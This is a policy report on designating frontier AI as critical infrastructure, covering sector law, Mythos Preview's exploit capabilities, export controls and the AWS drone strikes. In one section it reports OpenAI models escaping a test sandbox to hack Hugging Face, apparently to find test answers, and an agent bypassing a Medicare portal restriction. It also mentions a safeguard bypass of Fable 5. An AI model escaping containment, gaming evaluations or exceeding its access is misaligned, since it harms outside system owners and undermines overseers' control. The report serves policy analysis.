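# Governing Frontier AI as National Critical Infrastructure, from Energy Supply to Security

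## What critical infrastructure status means, and what AI depends on

Governments call a system critical infrastructure if losing it would debilitate the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. Power grids, water systems, hospitals and payment networks are familiar examples, and artificial intelligence is a newer candidate. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, run in large data centers that need electricity, water, fiber-optic cable and specialized chips. Government and industry increasingly use these models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants AI to have critical infrastructure status, published *The Invisible Backbone* in August 2026. The paper cites a 2024 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use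 does not establish dependence, since an office can use a tool every day and still manage without it.

Whether AI should have the status depends partly on what the status does. In the United States it does less than the name suggests.

### The legal definition and the 16 sectors

Congress wrote the U.S. definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Congress also made it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and manageable.

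The definition depends on the consequences of loss, but Congress set no threshold for "debilitating," and early attempts to apply it went badly. The federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it listed petting zoos and water parks alongside dams and nuclear plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and companies complained that even this list was of little use.

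Most of the daily work is done sector by sector instead. A sector is a group of assets, systems or networks that serve a common function. Each of the 16 sectors has a sector risk management agency, the federal agency assigned to help it manage its risks.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
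| Homeland Security, jointly with another agency | Government facilities (with the General Services Administration); transportation systems (with the Department of Transportation) |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
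| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Congress set out the lead agencies' duties in the defense authorization act for 2021. The agencies assess their sector's risks, pass on threat information, work with owners and operators, help manage incidents and prepare for emergencies. These duties are to assist and recommend, and carry no general power to give companies orders.

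The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, coordinates this arrangement. It also carries out the department's lead role in the eight sectors in the table's first row and provides technical services to companies in all 16 sectors. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a congressional hearing on November 19, 2026 and reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). Six days after the hearing, the White House announced that the agency would hire more than 400 people in the coming months.

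The current division of responsibilities comes from National Security Memorandum 22, which the White House issued on April 30, 2024 to replace a 2013 directive. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the memorandum kept the 16 sectors, confirmed CISA as national coordinator and called for minimum security requirements, on the grounds that voluntary efforts had reached their limits. It also required CISA to identify "systemically important entities," the organizations whose failure could cause cascading harm nationwide. Government can therefore set priorities among individual companies as well as whole sectors.

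President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, and a year later the Congressional Research Service still described no replacement. Newer documents point toward a narrower federal role. The White House (2026) released a resilience strategy in June that promises "a return to federalism," with states, companies and citizens doing more of the work. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the strategy CISA released in October gives less weight to planning for every kind of hazard and more to the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage.

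### What designation brings, and what it does not

Designation is a government's formal decision to treat a sector, company or site as critical infrastructure. It gives an American industry one federal agency whose staff learn the business, plan for its risks and chair the federal side of its coordinating council. Companies also get services, often for free. CISA will scan their networks for weaknesses, test their defenses by trying to break in, and help them respond to an intrusion. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) also lists tailored threat intelligence among the benefits and notes that the status matters when agencies decide where to direct limited resources.

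One of these benefits has weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished an advisory council that gave companies and officials a legal setting, exempt from open-meeting rules, for discussing vulnerabilities in confidence. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that industry leaders had since canceled meetings and refused to share findings from a cyber working group, and that there had been no news of the planned replacement since January.

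Designation imposes no binding safety rules. Such rules require separate legal authority and an agency willing to use it. Congress had given the Transportation Security Administration power to regulate pipelines, but for years the agency preferred voluntary standards. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Chemicals remain one of the 16 designated sectors even though Congress let the antiterrorism standards for chemical facilities lapse in July 2023. After that, CISA's inspectors, who had enforced the standards, could only offer help.

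Licensing is stricter than ordinary regulation because a company needs permission before it may operate. Public ownership is different from both, and designation as critical infrastructure does not change who owns a facility. A commercial nuclear plant can belong to a critical infrastructure sector, hold a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and have private shareholders.

Critical infrastructure status also doesn't come with a budget. Owners largely pay for their own security, and the agencies that are supposed to help them are short of money too. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials at several lead agencies told federal auditors in 2023 that they had "limited or no dedicated resources" for the work.

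Emergency powers also come from separate laws and orders, not from critical infrastructure status itself. The Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take specified measures during a declared grid security emergency, but under a separate statute with its own definition of critical electric infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many employers cited CISA's list of critical workers as their authority to stay open, but the list was advisory and had legal force only where states wrote it into their own orders.

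Designation can still decide who falls under another law. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write an incident reporting rule, which would require companies to tell a named authority about a serious event within a fixed time. The draft of April 2024 would apply to larger companies in any of the 16 sectors, and to smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector. Adding a sector would therefore probably bring more companies under the rule once it is final. In February 2026 the department was still arranging meetings to collect comments on the draft.

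### The test for a new sector

The same 2021 act required a review of the sector list and of the method for changing it. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) answered with five guiding questions for any candidate. Americans for Responsible Innovation merges the opening two, which leaves four conditions:

1. The candidate is a coherent sector, meaning a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
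2. Disruption could have debilitating effects on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.
3. There is a governance gap: existing rules, policies and institutions do not fully address the sector's risks.
4. The sector would benefit from coordination, because its main companies and agencies need a lasting partnership beyond the ones they already have.

A candidate has to meet all of the criteria. An industry whose failure would be disastrous can still fall short if existing regulators manage its risks adequately or its members already cooperate well enough. The department left room for judgment, describing the process as a deliberation that might produce several alternatives rather than "a fixed algorithm" that ends in a yes or no. The criteria do not include how advanced a technology is or how fast it is improving. Growing capability matters only if it changes whether the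 candidate meets one of them, for instance by making a disruption more damaging.

In 2021, the department's two candidates for new critical infrastructure sectors were space systems and the bioeconomy. A council of 30 federal departments and agencies then reviewed the whole list, considered possible new sectors, and sent its recommendations to the president in late 2023. Memorandum 22 later kept the same 16 sectors, adding neither candidate. Even without the status, space companies already had one feature of a designated sector, a center for sharing threat information that they founded in 2019.

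The U.S. Code now sets out the formal steps for changing the list. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Secretary of Homeland Security must review the list at least every five years and recommend changes to the president. The president has 180 days to accept or reject them and must explain the decision to Congress. The government must publish any change in the *Federal Register*.

### The AI stack

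The AI stack consists of chips, data centers, models, and the services that deliver the models to users. All of these layers depend on power and networks, and many data centers also need water for cooling. The companies that supply the electricity, water and communications already belong to designated sectors. Montgomery's testimony treats data centers as part of the communications and information technology sectors. Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 also names data centers among the infrastructure to harden. That makes them a priority but does not designate them as a sector. Britain and Australia have gone further and designated data centers as critical infrastructure, and American proposals would give AI its own sector.

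To see how the layers fit together, suppose a clerk in a county benefits office asks an AI assistant to summarize a long case file. The request leaves the building on an internet line, passes through an exchange point where networks meet, and travels by fiber to a data center that may be several states away. Software there checks the clerk's account and passes the request to a group of chips. The chips hold the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and use them to compute the summary a word or part of a word at a time. The text then travels back to the clerk. All of this equipment needs electricity, and the chips turn nearly all of theirs into heat that the cooling system must remove.

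| Layer that fails | What happens to the clerk's request |
|---|---|
| Power | The data center switches to backup, which at most AI sites is short-term. Then the assistant stops. A wrecked substation could keep the site offline for months. |
| Cooling water | The chips slow down or shut off before they overheat, unless the site can cool them another way. |
| Fiber | No answer arrives, even if the data center has power and every chip is working. |
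| Chips | A few dead chips go unnoticed. A halt in chip supply leaves today's request alone, but over months it blocks repairs and new capacity. |
| Model | If the weights are unavailable, the assistant stops until another model can take over. If someone has tampered with the model, the clerk may get a summary that looks normal and is wrong. |
| Service software | The clerk cannot log in, or the request never reaches a chip, though everything beneath is sound. |

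A provider with spare capacity can send the clerk's request to another site, so the loss of one data center need not become a national problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation identifies several limits to this protection. Traffic from widely scattered data centers passes through a small number of exchange points. Fiber, power lines and transport routes often share a corridor, where one storm or construction accident can cut them together. Many services also run on the same few models, so switching data centers does not fix a flaw in the model itself. Training a new model is more easily disrupted than answering requests because thousands of chips must work in step. Losing 0.1 percent of the data packets passing between them can stall the run.

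### The five functions of a response system

When a layer fails, the response depends on a national response system, a country's standing arrangements for detection, reporting, command, containment and recovery in a serious disruption. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. The clerk can see that the assistant has stopped, but not whether the cause is a cut cable or a cyberattack. Reporting means passing that information to an authority that can use it, which is harder when three different companies own the data center, the model and the county's software. Command determines who makes decisions, including whose service to restore first if there is not enough computing for everyone.

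Containment keeps the damage from spreading, and it often requires help from people far from the original fault. According to the Congressional Research Service, on the coldest day of the year in January 2019, a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the state's gas distribution system with collapse. The governor used the public alert system to plead with residents to turn down their thermostats, and automakers had to suspend production. Recovery means restoring service in a sensible order, with the cause repaired, so that the first surge of returning users does not bring the system down again.

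### AI as an asset and AI as a hazard

All of this treats AI as an asset that a country might lose to a storm, a power failure, a thief or a missile. Protecting that asset means guards, backup power, spare capacity and secure storage for model weights. AI can also be a hazard to others, as when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, or when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, enters computers without permission. Reducing that hazard means testing models before release, limiting what they may do, watching for misuse and strengthening the defenses of likely victims.

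The 2001 definition fits AI as an asset to protect far better than AI as a means of attack, because it concerns the "incapacity or destruction" of a system. If someone uses a model to attack a water utility, the attack may disable the utility, which already belongs to a designated sector, while the model keeps working perfectly. CISA deals with both the security of AI and its use in attacks. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, counts securing AI models among the main areas of AI security, and has separately warned that AI is speeding up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026).

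In some incidents, an AI product is both the target of an attack and a potential means of harming its users. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations, potentially exposing everyone who had installed it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the instructions failed to run only because the attacker had made a syntax error.

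## Claude Mythos Preview and the OpenAI agent breaches: how growing capability changes the case

Capability is not among the government's criteria for a new critical infrastructure sector, yet advocates of designation often begin with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation opens its paper with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The group argues that the model's skill at finding software flaws makes it important to national security and a target for foreign rivals. The case from growing capability rests on four claims:

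1. Stronger models take on more vital functions, so losing them would do more harm.
2. They are worth more to thieves and attackers.
3. They can do more damage to other infrastructure, either in an attacker's hands or by acting without permission.
4. They shorten the time that defenders have to fix a weakness.

Each claim could be true without making AI critical infrastructure. Loss of service and theft are reasons to protect AI companies, which is what designation is for. If a model damages other people's systems, that is a reason to regulate its developer. Faster attacks are mostly a reason to help the hospitals and utilities that attackers target.

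### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's researchers spent about a month using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report that demonstrated any flaw it found. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software.

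Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

The bigger change was in exploitation, which means writing code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, so a developer that trains a model to program better may also make it better at attacking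 software.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the simpler tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag." Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test simulated a 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

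No defenders responded to the attack on the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Cooling Tower was the more relevant simulation for critical infrastructure because it centers on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. The April version of the model failed it, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company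 network simulation in 6 of 10.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic aimed to repair the most widely shared software before other developers had models as strong. The named launch partners included no hospitals or utilities, although both would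 benefit from repairs to software they use. In October Anthropic opened its newer models to a wider range of security professionals through three tiers of access.

A private company thus decided which defenders would get access first. A lead federal agency for AI could have advised on that decision, with some knowledge of which water systems or hospitals were most exposed.

### Vital functions, and 19 days without Fable 5

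According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, a formal long-term program. The military has also used AI tools to help pick targets in real time during its operations in Iran. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools every day.

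These examples support the first claim unevenly because they differ in what would stop working, and for how long, if frontier models went offline. A fraud detector built ten years ago is not a frontier model and would keep running. Without coding assistants, software work would slow down, but most existing programs would carry on. Military targeting is a stronger example because minutes can matter and the staff may have no equally fast alternative.

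On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new frontier model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either version. The order did not apply to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended both versions for everyone.

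The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic answered that the finding was narrow. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

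On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

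Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he also kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch," and South Korea's president told officials to prepare as if access to Mythos would be cut off, according to OhmyNews.

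The world went 19 days without what was then Anthropic's most capable public model. Axios reported that the loss hurt the cyber defenses of allied countries, but the accounts of those weeks do not describe a bank, hospital or power company failing. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. This is weak evidence against calling any single frontier model vital, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few organizations could have built anything important on it. Losing a model that thousands of agencies and companies had used for a year would be a much harder test.

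The first claim is therefore the best remaining reason for designation, but it still needs proof. That would mean finding out which vital functions depend on which models, and whether each function could switch to another model in time. A sector risk management agency exists to do that sort of work.

The June order also showed that the government could already stop a model without any designation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why export control law fits frontier models badly. Export controls assume that a product or technical information crosses a border, but a frontier model usually stays on servers in the United States, and foreign customers only send it requests. Whether existing law clearly treats such access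 as an export is still in dispute.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Several proposals in Congress would now create such a process. This power would regulate developers directly and would be separate from designation.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

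Model weights attract thieves because they hold nearly all of a model's value and can be copied. They can cost billions of dollars to develop, and a thief who obtains them can run the model privately, without a subscription or anyone watching for misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model. Much of the difference between the public version and the restricted one is a set of filters that run alongside the model, and stolen weights would not include those filters.

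RAND, a policy research organization, gave the industry a way to discuss this problem in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
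| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same groups |

The highest security levels require secure data centers and hardware that companies cannot simply buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing RAND, says the necessary research remains underdeveloped and must span the whole industry.

It is harder to establish which of RAND's security levels developers have reached. When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, it excluded state programs that specifically target the company, so the standard falls short of RAND's top two levels. That benchmark is now old, and the models of late 2026 are far more useful to a foreign intelligence service. A company could therefore have improved its defenses since then and still have fallen further behind the attackers it faces.

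Distillation can copy a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. The copier sends the model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to respond the same way. The copy is usually imperfect, but it costs far less than developing the abilities from scratch. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, which described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models and directed federal agencies to share information with companies and work with them on countermeasures.

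Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier is a paying customer or appears to be one. At a June hearing, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, said that comparable foreign models used to appear 12 to 18 months after American ones, but that the gap had since fallen to roughly four to six months. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026) also quotes his view that the shorter gap and the growth of distillation are probably related. That link is an expert's judgment, and foreign developers have also improved through their own research.

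Theft is a good reason for the government to help AI companies defend themselves. No company can be expected to defeat a determined state intelligence service alone, and someone who copies models by querying several providers is easier to detect if those providers share information. Designation as critical infrastructure would give companies CISA's testing and threat warnings, and a recognized forum for sharing that information. The April memorandum ordered some of the same cooperation without designation. Making a careless developer reach security level 3 or 4 would still require a binding security rule.

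### The OpenAI agent breaches

Two breaches in the summer of 2026 tested the third claim outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models caused both during the company's evaluations, and no one had directed the models to attack either victim.

The larger breach took place in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

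The models also reached parts of OpenAI's own research network that they were not supposed to enter. This also matters for weight theft, because RAND's third level requires a developer to withstand someone who is already inside. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and tightened its monitoring.

The Australian breach came first but took much longer to surface. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around a restriction on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregated health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers described the effects as minor.

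| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 8 to 13 | June 19 |
| Victim detects it | By July 16, with the attack contained | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI discovers it | July 19 to 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20, when Hugging Face already knew of the attack | September 10, in an email that staff read the next day |
| Government learns of it | By July 16, when Hugging Face had told law enforcement | September 11 at the agency that runs the portal; September 15 at the national cyber agency |
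| Public learns of it | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI | September 24 |

The July dates for the attack come from OpenAI's August report, as Fortune (2026) summarized it. OpenAI has said that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Both accounts can be right. In Willison's timeline (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), OpenAI began investigating trouble on its own network on July 19. On July 20, it contacted Hugging Face about leaked credentials and learned that Hugging Face was part of the same incident.

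Hugging Face fared better than Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, because it was monitoring its own systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on July 24, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's own sites five weeks earlier.

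Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to trace the delays in finding and reporting the breach. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find it, in a review of billions of test and training runs, and another four weeks to send notice. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

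The prime minister's office learned of the breach roughly 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI did not write to anyone in the government for the first 83. Designation tends to create a standing contact between AI companies and a lead agency, which might have saved most of the last nine days. Saving many of the first 83 would have required better monitoring and a reporting deadline for OpenAI.

Voluntary disclosure has a poor record here too. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

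Australia responded by planning new rules for developers. Albanese announced on November 10 that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The plans include mandatory safety standards, a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and a duty to report breaches within a time limit that has not been decided, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach did not break any current law. Australia already designates data centers as critical infrastructure, but that status had not filled this gap in the law.

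In the United States, CISA's draft incident reporting rule would leave a similar gap because it applies to companies that suffer a cyber incident. If the rule had been in force and had covered OpenAI, the company might have had to report the trouble on its own network in July. But a developer has not suffered an incident when its agent breaks into someone else's website while the developer's own systems run normally.

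The European Union already regulates general-purpose models directly. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission, the union's executive, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption excludes internal testing, which is when the OpenAI breaches happened.

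Solid evidence therefore supports the third claim, but it is an argument for regulating developers. The people who needed protection were the owners of other systems, and rules on containment, monitoring and prompt notice address that problem directly.

### Less time to repair

The fourth claim concerns how much time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Software makers repair a flaw by issuing a patch, an update that customers then have to install. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) points out that the patch itself shows attackers where the flaw is. Customers who have not yet installed it are exposed, and a model that can work backward from a patch to an attack leaves them less time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the usual interval between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen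 from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That average hides enormous variation, but the interval is clearly shrinking.

Repairs have not sped up to match discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Some of that delay was deliberate, because human reviewers checked the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping volunteer maintainers with bad ones. People still have to write, test and install the fixes, and a hospital cannot restart its systems whenever an update arrives.

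Restricting access to a strong model allows a little time for this work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) measured the lag in October between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones. Counting from April 2026, a lag of six to seven months ends in October or November. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The timing is consistent with downloadable models having caught up, but resold access and better tools could also explain the rise.

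The Federal Bureau of Investigation followed on December 5 with a warning that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

The British center also gave the best reason not to panic, judging that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but otherwise not new. In April, the AI Security Institute had similarly advised organizations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep proper logs.

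That advice is sound, but many of the organizations that need it most cannot afford to follow it. At the June hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google asked for grants so that the people running local water and power systems would not have to face hostile states alone. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said that many state and local networks still have basic vulnerabilities. He put much of the blame on the companies that sell them flawed software, and wanted those companies to use frontier models to fix their products. A small utility that installs updates once a month may have been safe when few criminals had the skill to attack it, but it is less safe when an attempt costs almost nothing.

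Together, the autumn warnings strengthen the case for spending on the sectors that already have critical infrastructure status. Utilities need staff to install patches, software makers need to ship fewer flaws, and CISA needs enough people to help both. Making AI its own sector would do little to meet these needs. It would help most by giving developers a reliable way to report the vulnerabilities they find to the operators at risk, but the government has begun to build one without designating AI a sector. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

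## The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones disabled data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents computing and storage to other organizations. The attack was physical, unlike the earlier cases, in which attackers and stray AI agents got into computers through software. Iran was launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states in response to an attack by the United States and Israel on February 28. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), the drone strikes were the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI.

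### Two direct hits, three damaged sites

Accounts differ on whether Iran hit two data centers or three. AWS said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is not publicly known whether the Bahrain drone narrowly missed the data center or had another target.

Accounts also differ on the timing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the first two strikes before sunrise on March 1 and the third later that morning. The public log AWS kept during the outage puts the first strike at about 4:30 that afternoon, UAE time. The next morning, AWS began investigating failures at the second UAE site and the Bahrain site within minutes of each other. The log is probably more reliable, although it records when services failed rather than when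 each drone hit.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. The table gives local times, and Bahrain is an hour behind the UAE.

| Date in 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Objects strike a data center at about 4:30 p.m. and start a fire. One of three zones goes down. | Service is normal. |
| March 2 | A second zone fails at about 10 a.m. | One zone fails at about 9 a.m. |
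| March 3 | Customers can retrieve newly saved files, but many older ones are still out of reach. | The damaged zone still has no power. |
| April | AWS says the region cannot reliably support customers' applications. | A second zone fails, and the whole region becomes unavailable. |
| September 15 | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in the first zone to fail. | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in this region. |
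| November 13 | AWS still lists the region as disrupted. | AWS still lists the region as disrupted. |

Drones caused further disruption in Bahrain in late March, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, as reported in TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim remains unconfirmed, and Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for about three months.

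A data center's owner may have little control over its own recovery after an attack. After the first strike, firefighters shut off the building's power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Water from the firefighting caused further damage at some of the sites.

Customers found out the cause slowly. AWS's first notices described a "localized power issue." About five hours after the strike, AWS mentioned "objects that struck the data center," and it took about 36 hours to say publicly that the objects were drones. On March 3 it switched to contacting affected customers directly, and it did not post another public update on either region until April 30.

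### Banking, payments, taxis and food delivery

The effects quickly reached people in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. On March 2, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact center and sent customers with urgent business to its branches. The branches were little use to the many workers who depend on their phones to collect wages and send money home, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* points out. Emirates NBD reported delays in phone and WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent problems online. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also had outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. So did the financial company Sarwa, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*. Careem said it was fully operational again by Tuesday, March 3, according to Tech Newsday's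 *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

Delays in food delivery are harder to attribute to the data center outages. Careem, Talabat and Deliveroo all warned of longer waits, but *UAE food delivery apps flag slower service amid regional tensions* (Ellichipuram, 2026) links the delays to emergency measures that restricted transport and staff movement across the country. Those restrictions would have delayed couriers even if every server had worked.

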